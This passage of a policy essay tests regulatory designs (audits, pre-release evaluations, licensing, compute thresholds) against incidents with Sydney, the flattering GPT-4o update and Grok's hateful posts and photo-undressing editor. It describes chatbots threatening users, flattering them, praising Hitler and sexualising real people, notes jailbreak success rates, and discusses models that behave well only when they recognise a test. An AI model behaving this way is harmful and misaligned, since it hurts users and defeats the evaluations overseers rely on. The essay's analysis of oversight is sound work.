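The main proposal from the safety side is the Future of Life Institute's certificate, which accredited auditors would grant before release. The institute wanted this for general-purpose models, models trained with a lot of computing power, and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. To get a certificate, the developer would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures to reduce the risks, and disclose the risks that remained.

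The institute's design would have suited the image editor, because xAI would have needed outside approval to release it. It suits the July posts less well, because the draft European law behind the proposal required a new assessment after any "substantial modification", and three lines of text might not have counted as one. The ethics design is better at uncovering problems that build up after release, such as user complaints, but outsiders who find a fault may be able to do little except publish it or tell a regulator. A law could combine the two designs by giving outsiders access and letting a regulator act on what they find.

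Neither design works well if the company sets the standard. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and wants a public classification that would make these choices visible. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated two days after X released the image editor, describes how xAI carefully measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. An auditor could confirm that xAI had measured both properly without discovering that Grok would undress strangers in photos.

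### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, is an example of how an audit law can fail. Since July 2023, employers that use certain of these tools have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the "impact ratio" is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but the city's law does not forbid a low ratio.

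For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a report uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is hiding a bad result.

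Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and had found 116 by November 2024, including audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Most of the reported results looked acceptable under the rule of thumb, but missing data could often have reversed this. In the example above, another 50 applicants might not have stated their sex, and 10 of them might have advanced. If all 50 were women, the women's rate would fall to 50 of 150, or 33%, and the impact ratio to 0.67. If all were men, the ratio would be 1, and the auditor cannot know which figure is closer to the truth.

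New York City enforced Local Law 144 badly. State auditors found 17 possible breaches at 32 companies where the city's own agency had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the state comptroller's statement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

A chatbot law would be easy to evade if it also let companies decide which features need an audit. Under such a law, xAI might have avoided an audit by calling its image editor a minor update. Lawmakers could prevent this by specifying which features require an audit, and could make breaches easier to spot by keeping a public register of the results.

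The EU now has stronger powers over AI companies themselves. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It is too early to tell whether these powers will work better than New York's.

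### An audit plan for Grok's image editor

Suppose a law had required an independent audit before any company let the public use AI to alter photographs of real people. A regulator would have chosen the auditor and collected the fee from the company, so the auditor would not have depended on the company for future work.

The auditor could have applied xAI's own terms of service, which forbid users to undress real people, instead of a contested ethical standard. The auditor could also have anticipated the problem, because the Consumer Federation of America issued a warning in August 2025.

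Adult volunteers would supply photographs and consent to the tests. The auditor would then ask the image editor to undress or sexualise the volunteers, using plain requests as well as slang and misspellings. The auditor would run the tests on X, in the Grok app and on the website, since safeguards on one may not cover the others.

The number of requests determines how rare a fault the auditor can detect:

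chance of detecting the fault = 1 − (1 − share of requests that succeed)^(number of requests)

If 1% of requests succeeded, 300 requests would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of revealing the fault. The actual editor complied so readily that a handful would probably have been enough. But even a 1% failure rate would produce 10,000 abusive images from a million requests, so the auditor would have to keep checking after release even if the editor passed this test.

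| When | What the auditor tests | What stops the editor | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before release | 300 requests to sexualise adult volunteers on each of X, the app and the website | Any success | The auditor withholds the certificate, and the company may appeal to the regulator |
| Four weeks before release | Whether filters recognise photographs of children and block such requests before making an image | Any failure | The auditor withholds the certificate |
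| Every day for the first month | A random sample of 600 images posted publicly | Any sexualised image of a child, or more than six of real adults | The company must suspend the editor within hours, and the regulator can order it to |
| After any change to instructions, filters or access | The tests from before release | The same results as before release | The auditor suspends the certificate |

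Sexual images of children are illegal to make even as a test, so the auditor would examine the filters instead. The daily sample would cover what those checks missed. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, about 0.5% of Grok's images were sexualised images of children. At that rate, a sample of 600 images would have about a 95% chance of including at least one, so the auditor would probably have found the problem on the first day.

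This plan might be more elaborate than necessary. An xAI employee could have found the main fault in an afternoon, but nobody outside the company knows whether anyone looked for it. If nobody did, a simple duty to test would probably have been enough. If xAI knew what the editor would do and released it anyway, only someone with the power to block the release could have stopped it.

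## Pre-deployment evaluations tested against the incidents

Microsoft tested Sydney before releasing it. OpenAI also tested the ChatGPT update that it released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it flattered people. A law that only required companies to test their models would have changed little in either case. The incidents mainly support testing how a chatbot behaves, whereas safety researchers have put more emphasis on testing what a model can do. Testing also helps only if somebody acts on the results.

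### How an evaluation works

Testers first decide what counts as a failure, such as helping with a crime. They write or collect prompts that might cause that failure, give the prompts to the model and grade its replies. When there are thousands of replies, a second AI model often does most of the grading. The grades give a failure rate, and somebody has to decide whether it is low enough to release the model.

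SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that Grok complied with 0.93% of harmful requests in a test, compared with 1.10% for the previous version. The company collected both blatant and well-disguised requests and translated them from English into five other languages. A separate model judged whether Grok refused correctly. The company does not say alongside these results what compliance rate would have delayed the release.

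Two tests of the same weakness can give opposite results. When testers tried to trick Grok 4.6 into ignoring its safeguards, one set of attacks succeeded less often than against the previous version (0.04%, down from 0.73%), while another succeeded more often (3.9%, up from 1.5%). SpaceXAI also corrected its results on four tests, including those for self-harm and dishonesty, five days after the date on the card.

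### Capabilities and behaviour

A capability test measures the most a model can do, so testers often switch off its safeguards. A behaviour test measures what the model tends to do when people use or provoke it. SpaceXAI ran both kinds on Grok 4.6. Without safeguards, the model scored 67.4% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which requires knowledge that could also help somebody make a weapon. In a behaviour test, it refused every dangerous request about biology. These results are compatible because a model can have dangerous knowledge and still refuse to share it.

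Safety researchers have a good reason to emphasise capabilities. If a model cannot help make a weapon, nobody has to predict how it will respond to every clever request for one. Behaviour varies much more with the situation, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. Safety researchers also test behaviour, especially deception. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with solid tests for scheming.

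The chatbot incidents were failures of behaviour. People already knew that a language model could write a threat or praise Hitler, but not whether a particular product would. For example, the tests for dangerous capabilities that xAI reportedly ran on Grok 4 would not have revealed its tendency to look up Elon Musk's opinions.

### Why short tests missed Sydney's behaviour

Microsoft tested Sydney's behaviour, including in simulated conversations. It probably missed the problem partly because hostile replies became more common as conversations grew longer.

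Microsoft explains that the model receives each user message along with the recent conversation, the system prompt and any search results. It bases its reply on all of this text. Once the chatbot has written something hostile, that text becomes part of the model's input, which makes another hostile reply more likely. The system prompt may also have less influence as the conversation grows, because its own length stays the same.

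About a week after the release, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that problems arose in sessions of 15 or more questions and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

As an illustration, if each reply had a 0.1% chance of turning hostile, a conversation with five replies would go wrong about 0.5% of the time, and one with 50 replies about 4.9% of the time. If the danger began only after the fifteenth reply, a company could run a million five-reply tests without finding it.

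Long tests require more resources, but Microsoft already had a program that could simulate a user. Conversation length may not have been the only problem, since the user who complained from India did not blame it. A thorough test would have varied both conversation length and the kind of provocation.

Companies have since published more tests like these. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists mental-health tests with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. SpaceXAI now reports how often Grok gives in to attacks spread over many messages.

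### Who could have stopped Sydney

Better tests might not have been enough, because Microsoft had already received warnings. Users in India had complained. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers.

Microsoft states that it and OpenAI set up the procedures for their joint safety board in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before release. Many safety researchers now want something similar from governments. But Microsoft reportedly skipped the review for its test in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises the New Yorker's investigation, adds that OpenAI had advised against the test.

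Reviews triggered by capability can also miss weak models that behave badly. The chatbot that insulted the Indian user might not have triggered a review if it ran on one of Microsoft's older models.

Microsoft argued that only public use could reveal such problems, and the limited preview did expose Sydney's behaviour before most people could use it. But testing "in the wild", which NYU Stern criticises, is a poor substitute for acting on complaints the company already has. It is also harder to justify if participants do not know what they are testing, as the New Yorker reported of the Indian test.

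The Sydney incident therefore supports compulsory testing mainly if the law also specifies who must see the results and who can stop the release. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the safety frameworks of five leading developers, including xAI, sometimes lacked "clear decision authority". A law could require a regulator's permission for release or make a named executive answerable for the decision.

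### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

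OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. Its sycophancy, or tendency to tell people what they want to hear, seems to have arisen from the scores that OpenAI gives a model's answers during fine-tuning. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

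Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of abilities and behaviour mostly looked good. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mainly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions such as those about suicide. OpenAI tracked deception and hallucination more to measure progress than to block a release. It had no release test for sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers, who chat with each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

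OpenAI released the update because users had responded positively, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The user trial was poorly suited to finding the fault, because people tend to rate a chatbot highly when it flatters them. Favourable ratings were a poor guide with Sydney too. In the new Bing's first week, 71% of users' ratings of its answers were positive, while its hostile conversations were spreading online.

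The GPT-4o incident supports testing for specific kinds of bad behaviour, since a good sycophancy test would probably have caught the problem. It gives little support to a general duty to test, which OpenAI would have met. The company promised to treat faults in personality, honesty and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is its testers' judgement. The rule is sensible, but OpenAI can waive it. A law requiring companies to record and disclose testers' objections could discourage companies from overruling them.

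A test can also fail to measure the problem it is named for. SpaceXAI's sycophancy test checks whether Grok abandons a correct answer when a user confidently asserts a wrong one. Grok 4.6 did so only 0.04% of the time. A chatbot could pass this test and still praise a user's reckless plan to quit a job, because there may be no correct answer to abandon.

### Rare failures

Even a well-designed test can miss a failure that happens rarely. Suppose a chatbot fails in one of every 10,000 conversations, and that the test conversations resemble real ones. The formula from the image editor's audit gives 1,000 tests only about a 9.5% chance of revealing the failure. The number of tests that gives a 95% chance is:

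number of tests = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

If people have a million conversations with the chatbot each day, the same failure will appear about 100 times a day. The public would take about 43 minutes to have as many conversations as the testers did.

| Share of conversations that fail | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Failures a day in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
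| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 10 |

A company with a very popular chatbot therefore has to keep looking for failures after release. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harms that emerge in use, because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every harm. They also warn that people may mistake pre-release test results for assurances of safety.

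Grok's failures, however, were not rare. In a letter on the U.S. Senate's website (2025), sixteen members of Congress wrote that in July 2025 Grok repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. Its image editor produced millions of sexualised pictures. A few hundred well-chosen tests should have been enough to find either fault.

### Models that recognise tests

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is no longer a safe assumption. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that models were distinguishing between the two more often. This can matter even if a model isn't trying to deceive anyone, because test prompts often look artificial and training may have taught the model to respond to such prompts with particular care.

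Suppose the chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations recognises half of all tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would then need about 60,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough. The obvious answer is to make tests more realistic, and xAI (2026) says in its current safety framework that it is still working on this.

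Nothing suggests that Sydney or Grok passed testing by detecting that they were being tested, and users easily found their faults. Such detection is a greater problem for the dangers that safety researchers fear most, because a capable model that behaved well only when observed could pass behavioural tests and then cause serious harm.

### Why testing once would not have stopped Grok's posts

Grok had been answering the public for months before it praised Hitler in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's timeline, which says that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally restored old instructions. xAI noticed bad replies the next morning. Tests done before the model's release could not have covered this later change.

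Gary Marcus had raised this problem in Communications of the ACM after Sydney. He complained that companies could update their chatbots whenever they liked, and worried that each new model might need its fine-tuning redone. He gave the example of a DeepMind system that set records on Atari games but failed at one of them after a change as small as moving the paddle a few pixels.

Software engineers deal with this through regression testing, running a fixed set of tests before every change goes live. For Grok, these tests would have needed to include whole threads from X, some of them hateful. One of the three lines that xAI blamed was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, so a polite question on its own might have produced an acceptable reply. If xAI had run its experiments before the update, rather than after the posts appeared, it would probably have prevented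 the incident with little effort.

The "white genocide" remarks of May 2025 would have been harder to prevent with pre-deployment testing. If an employee changed the prompt without permission, as xAI said, that person would presumably have skipped any voluntary test too. Testing would have helped only if xAI's software had blocked new instructions until they passed.

In their letter, members of Congress asked what tests xAI ran before updating Grok, whether any covered antisemitism, and whether there were warning signs before the changes in May and July. These questions suit the incidents well because they apply to every update, not just new models.

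### What xAI has published since Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Google and OpenAI had also released models before publishing their reports, but Nolan found that xAI appeared to have skipped the step entirely.

On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) issued a risk framework that covered malicious use and loss of control. By November it had also published a report on Grok 4, which its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) refers to. The company tested how easily people could abuse Grok 4.1 and whether it had worrying tendencies or abilities that could be used for harm. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, assesses harmful manipulation.

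*SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reported that the company launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026 without a model card. SpaceXAI later published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, whose stated main purpose is to describe the model's capabilities. In September, the company released Grok 4.7 with what *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) called safety upgrades.

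xAI now discloses far more than it did in July 2025, but its tests still fit Grok's public failures poorly. The Grok 4.6 card lists no separate test for hate speech, although the general set of harmful requests may include some. The model complied with none of the requests in the child-safety test, but it produces only text, so this result is no evidence about the image editor. The company also published the card before adding the model to X, where different instructions could change its behaviour.

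xAI's current framework, dated 30 June 2026, leaves a similar gap. The company promises a full assessment of its most capable models at least once a year, and says that it may run smaller tests after events such as the release of an updated model or a serious incident. It does not list a new system prompt among these events, although elsewhere in the framework it counts system prompts as a safeguard. xAI could therefore follow its framework and still repeat the mistake of July 2025.

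### California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the new law's approach "very light-touch".

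The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to write, publish and implement a safety framework. Developers must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. The law also protects whistleblowers, which might help expose a skipped safety review.

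SB 53 would have applied most clearly to the missing report on Grok 4. It also turns a company's published promises into legal duties. In the week the governor signed it, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported that xAI had broken the policy it published that August. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its published policy. But each company writes its own framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less, as it can under consumer protection law. xAI says its December 2025 framework complies with SB 53.

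The law would have done little about the chatbot incidents. It addresses catastrophic risk, roughly defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Sydney's threats and Grok's posts fall far below that threshold, and the image editor caused a different kind of injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly requires large developers to publish how they manage the most severe risks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Such fast reporting would be useful after an incident like Sydney, but the Act covers only much more serious events.

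The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, two days after Grok's worst posts. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. xAI bases its current framework on the code's safety chapter and concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI uses "harmful manipulation" to mean the misuse of a highly manipulative model to cause large-scale harm, rather than behavior like that of Sydney or the updated GPT-4o.

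The European approach is somewhat broader than the American one because it also covers damage to fundamental rights. A regulator could argue that millions of sexualised images qualify. The AI Act's duties already applied when X released the image editor, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026.

The table shows whether these rules would have required the right test if they had been in force and enforceable at the time.

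| Episode | Test that would probably have helped | California or New York law | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, 2023 | Long conversations with varied provocation | No | Probably not |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery and encouragement of risky plans | No | Probably not |
| Grok posts, July 2025 | Replies to hateful threads after every change | No | Probably not |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | Requests to undress volunteers in photographs | No | Possibly, as a risk to fundamental rights |

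A law designed around these incidents would apply to any widely used chatbot, however capable, and would require the company to test a short list of behaviours before each significant change, including changes to the system prompt. The company would have to keep the results and record who approved the release. This would cost much less than a full assessment of catastrophic risk, and it would probably have prevented Grok's posts of July 2025 if xAI had acted on the results.

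## Licensing and compute oversight tested against the incidents

Under a licensing system, a company would need a regulator's permission to release a chatbot, whereas a testing requirement alone would let the company release it even after a bad result. Most proposals would require licences only for the most capable models, identified by training compute. The incidents give some support for a regulator that can stop or suspend a product, but little for using compute to choose which products to license, because the amount of computing power behind these chatbots had little to do with how they misbehaved.

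### How a licence would work

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described two kinds of licence. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and researchers at GovAI.

A deployment licence would allow a developer to release a frontier model widely. The developer would apply after training the model, with evidence that it had met safety standards. By then, the developer would have tested the model for dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons, and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would also have examined it.

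A developer would need a development licence before training a model. To get one, it would have to show that it could protect the model from theft, that it kept a register of incidents and that it had assessed the risks of the planned training run. Anderljung and colleagues would require the licence this early because somebody might steal or leak a model before its release, and because companies use new models internally before the public sees them. American law already has similar requirements in a few fields. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and people who handle the most dangerous germs and toxins must, in most cases, register with the government and accept inspections.

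A model assessed as posing no severe risk to public safety would need no extra restrictions. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer might release the model under close monitoring for about a year. A model with some dangerous uses would need safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. If a severe risk remained whatever the developer did, the model could not be released. After a release, the developer would repeat a shorter assessment every few months and before any large update.

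Gary Marcus proposed a different design at a hearing on 16 May 2023, officially recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He focused on how many people a product would reach, telling the senators that if a company wants to introduce something to 100 million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". The company would have to argue that the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outsiders would check the argument. An agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it.

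Both designs borrow from the approval of medicines, and Carpenter (2024) doubts that the model transfers easily, because the product that needs approval is hard to define and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms. Chatbots illustrate the first difficulty because a company can change a chatbot's instructions after approval, while a pill's ingredients stay the same. xAI's instructions to Grok caused trouble three times in six months.

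A regulator would also need a workable definition of danger. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that turning a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a test involves value judgements and is sometimes technically impossible. In the United States, developers could also challenge a licensing law in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment does not rule out such a law, but that the government would have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Otherwise, refusing a license might violate the developer's right to a fair procedure.

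### Why governments look at computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons for regulating compute. Training an advanced model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of electricity. A government can restrict access to chips far more easily than access to data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Compute is also easy to measure, and a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of the chips.

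Oversight usually starts with reporting. A developer tells the government about any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, ideally before the run begins. Cloud companies check who their large customers are and report any that might be doing a run of that size. The government can use the reports just to learn about upcoming models, or it can require a licence for runs above the threshold.

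The regulator can check a developer's figures against the hardware. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A developer that had used the whole data centre for three months could not plausibly report a run of fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

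However, a large data centre may not be used for frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing power probably goes to other work. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing, which a cloud company may not know.

### Which chatbots a threshold would have covered

A rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter (an adjustable value in the model) for each training token (a fragment of text). The computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process the token, then about four more operations per parameter to work backwards through the model and calculate how each parameter should change. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

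Training a model that uses 300 billion parameters for each of 12 trillion tokens would take 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.2 × 10¹³), or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is roughly the scale of GPT-4, the model behind Sydney. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's figure, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ operations and calls that similar to GPT-4.

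xAI's models are larger. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶. Its estimate for Grok 4 is about 5 × 10²⁶, or roughly 25 times GPT-4. Epoch AI cautions that this figure relies on vague public statements by xAI.

Microsoft never published Tay's size. A generous guess for a 2016 chatbot might be 100 million parameters trained on a billion tokens, which gives 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Even if that is a thousand times too low, Tay would be far below every proposed threshold.

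| Incident | Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Unnamed | About 6 × 10¹⁷ (a guess) | No | No |
| Sydney, 2023 | GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Probably | No |
| Grok posts, May and July 2025 | Grok 3 | More than 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Grok looking up Musk's opinions, July 2025 | Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | Image model | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |

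Coverage therefore depends heavily on the threshold a law sets. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. That threshold would probably have covered Sydney, although the low estimate of its training compute is exactly 10²⁵. American lawmakers have preferred 10²⁶, which would not have covered Sydney.

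The misbehaviour did not increase with compute. Tay used by far the least and failed within a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about as much as GPT-4 and did not become known for threatening people. The closest comparison is between Sydney and the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released with GPT-4 in March 2023. Their models were the same size and perhaps came from the same training run, but Sydney was hostile and ChatGPT was fairly polite.

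The decisions that went wrong required hardly any compute. Fine-tuning a model of GPT-4's size on 100 million tokens of example conversations would take about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 0.001% of the compute used in its original training. Rewriting Grok's system prompt required no training.

### What a licence would have changed

Even a threshold low enough to cover Sydney might not have stopped its release. A controllability test could have revealed the hostility if the test conversations were long enough. But insulting users is not a severe risk to public safety, so under the scheme Anderljung and colleagues proposed, the model would presumably have received its licence without extra restrictions. They wrote that licensing the systems of the time could impose burdens out of proportion to the risks.

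Marcus's design would have suited Sydney better. Microsoft could probably have run its small preview in February 2023 without permission, so people would still have had the disturbing conversations. But the company would then have needed approval to expand, and the reviewers would have had those conversations as evidence. They might also have asked for earlier complaints and found the ones from India. This would have limited the incident, although Microsoft did so anyway by shortening the chats.

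A licence for Grok's model would not have prevented the posts of July 2025 unless its conditions covered changes to the system prompt. Anderljung and colleagues recommend a new assessment before "large updates" but don't define the term, which leaves the same loophole as the Future of Life Institute's certificate. The threat of losing the licence could have helped more. After the incidents in February and May, a regulator could have warned xAI that another failure would take Grok offline, which might have made the company test its instructions. But a regulator may hesitate to put a large company out of business over a few sentences. A power to suspend one feature for a few days, like the one Ofcom's director suggested, would be easier to use.

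The image editor is the hardest incident to address by licensing frontier models, because it may well have run on a model below the threshold and similar tools already existed. *Frontier AI Regulation* anticipated this kind of abuse in 2023, with the example of somebody altering a person's picture without consent to harass them. The paper used the example to argue that harm can depend on circumstances that nobody can see while developing the model. That is a good reason to regulate the product, as the audit of the image editor would have done.

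### The case for requiring permission

Supporters of licensing can accept all this and still argue that the incidents help their case. Microsoft reportedly skipped a safety review for its test in India. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, although some expert testers had doubts, and xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. These leading companies were all in a hurry. If they would release a dangerous model the same way, somebody outside the company should have the power to block the release.

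The timing matters because some releases are irreversible. Microsoft could take Tay down and shorten Sydney's conversations because both ran on computers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot withdraw or restrict it, since anybody may have kept a copy. Users posted the parameters of Meta's LLaMA on several websites within a week of its announcement. If such a model could help somebody start a pandemic, compensation and fines would come too late. A duty to test would come early enough, but only a power to refuse permission would stop a company that had seen the results and wanted to release the model anyway.

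The argument for licensing and compute oversight is strong for dangerous models, but the incidents support only its premise that companies act hastily. Most of the incidents were reversible in the sense that the company could withdraw or restrict the product. But the women whose photographs Grok altered could not take back the copies, so even an ordinary product can do lasting harm.

### Enforcement and the power of large companies

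In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reject licensing and compare it to the control of nuclear weapons. Criminals can ignore a licensing law, so governments would have to monitor data centres. As training becomes cheaper, they would have to monitor more of them, with the cooperation of nearly every country. Narayanan and Kapoor think licensing would gain a few years at most.

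Their main evidence is the falling cost of training. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. They also estimate that Falcon, one of the most capable open language models in 2023, cost less than $1 million to train. Training used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the hourly prices they quote, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a good discount. Many organisations could afford even the higher figure.

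The same trend makes a compute threshold less effective over time. If language models also became 44 times more efficient in seven years, entirely by needing fewer operations, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 2.3 × 10²⁴. It would be just as capable but would fall below both the American and the European thresholds.

A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and it expects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator that began with one or two applications would soon have dozens, most of them probably for models far behind the leading ones.

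Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold by formula as models become more efficient. They would also exempt models that should perform worse than one already shown to be safe. These adjustments would help, though the exemption requires judging capabilities, which a compute threshold was supposed to avoid. A harder gap to close is that a company could publish a model just below the threshold, and somebody else could train it further until the total compute exceeded the limit.

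Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that licensing would concentrate power. If only a few companies are allowed to build the best models, thousands of apps will depend on the same models and share their security flaws. A job applicant rejected by one employer's hiring software might be rejected by every employer's. The licensed companies would have more influence over what people read and believe, and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who do not understand the technology.

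Support from the largest companies made these fears more plausible. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* notes that Brad Smith of Microsoft endorsed licences shortly after Sam Altman of OpenAI did. At the hearing, Altman saw some benefit in having few companies at the frontier, because governments would have fewer to watch. The same companies could afford a long application that a start-up might not be able to.

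These two objections are in some tension, because a licence that nobody can enforce will not do much to protect incumbents from competition. They could both be true if honest start-ups obeyed the law and criminals did not. Even then, licensing would still slow the spread of the most capable models, because few criminals have the resources to build them. Supporters can also reply that a delay of a few years is worthwhile if researchers use it to develop defences.

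The fear of regulatory capture is harder to answer. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge it and propose rotating officials between jobs, consulting independent experts and making regulators wait before they join a company they have regulated. These precautions are sensible, but the regulator would still need expertise that is concentrated in the companies it licenses. An audit by an outsider the company does not choose creates less of this dependence, because no single agency controls who may enter the market.

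### From the Senate hearing to SB 1047

The May 2023 hearing made licensing a mainstream proposal. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which no one may build without a licence, and Altman agreed that an agency should be able to put a company out of business. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and wanted existing regulators to focus on risky uses, such as influencing elections, rather than on the technology itself.

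Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human abilities across most fields, and "not for what these models are capable of today." He did not base the proposal on chatbot incidents. His examples were a model that could copy itself onto other computers and one that could help create new biological agents. He called a compute threshold the easiest way to decide who needed a licence, but preferred to define the capabilities that would require one.

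Marcus did base his argument on chatbot incidents. He described one chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and another that seemed to have played a role in a suicide. A third had helped a user who pretended to be a girl of 13 to plan how she could deceive her parents and go away with a man of 31. These cases support a safety review for widely used products, since all three harms came from ordinary conversation and none required an unusually powerful model.

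*Frontier AI Regulation*, published two months later, mentions Sydney only by citing a *Washington Post* story about the chatbot "going off the rails." The story is the source for a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that companies must deploy a model to a million people before they discover some of its abilities. The paper uses this remark to show that abilities can be hard to predict, but the remark could equally support Microsoft's decision to learn from a public preview.

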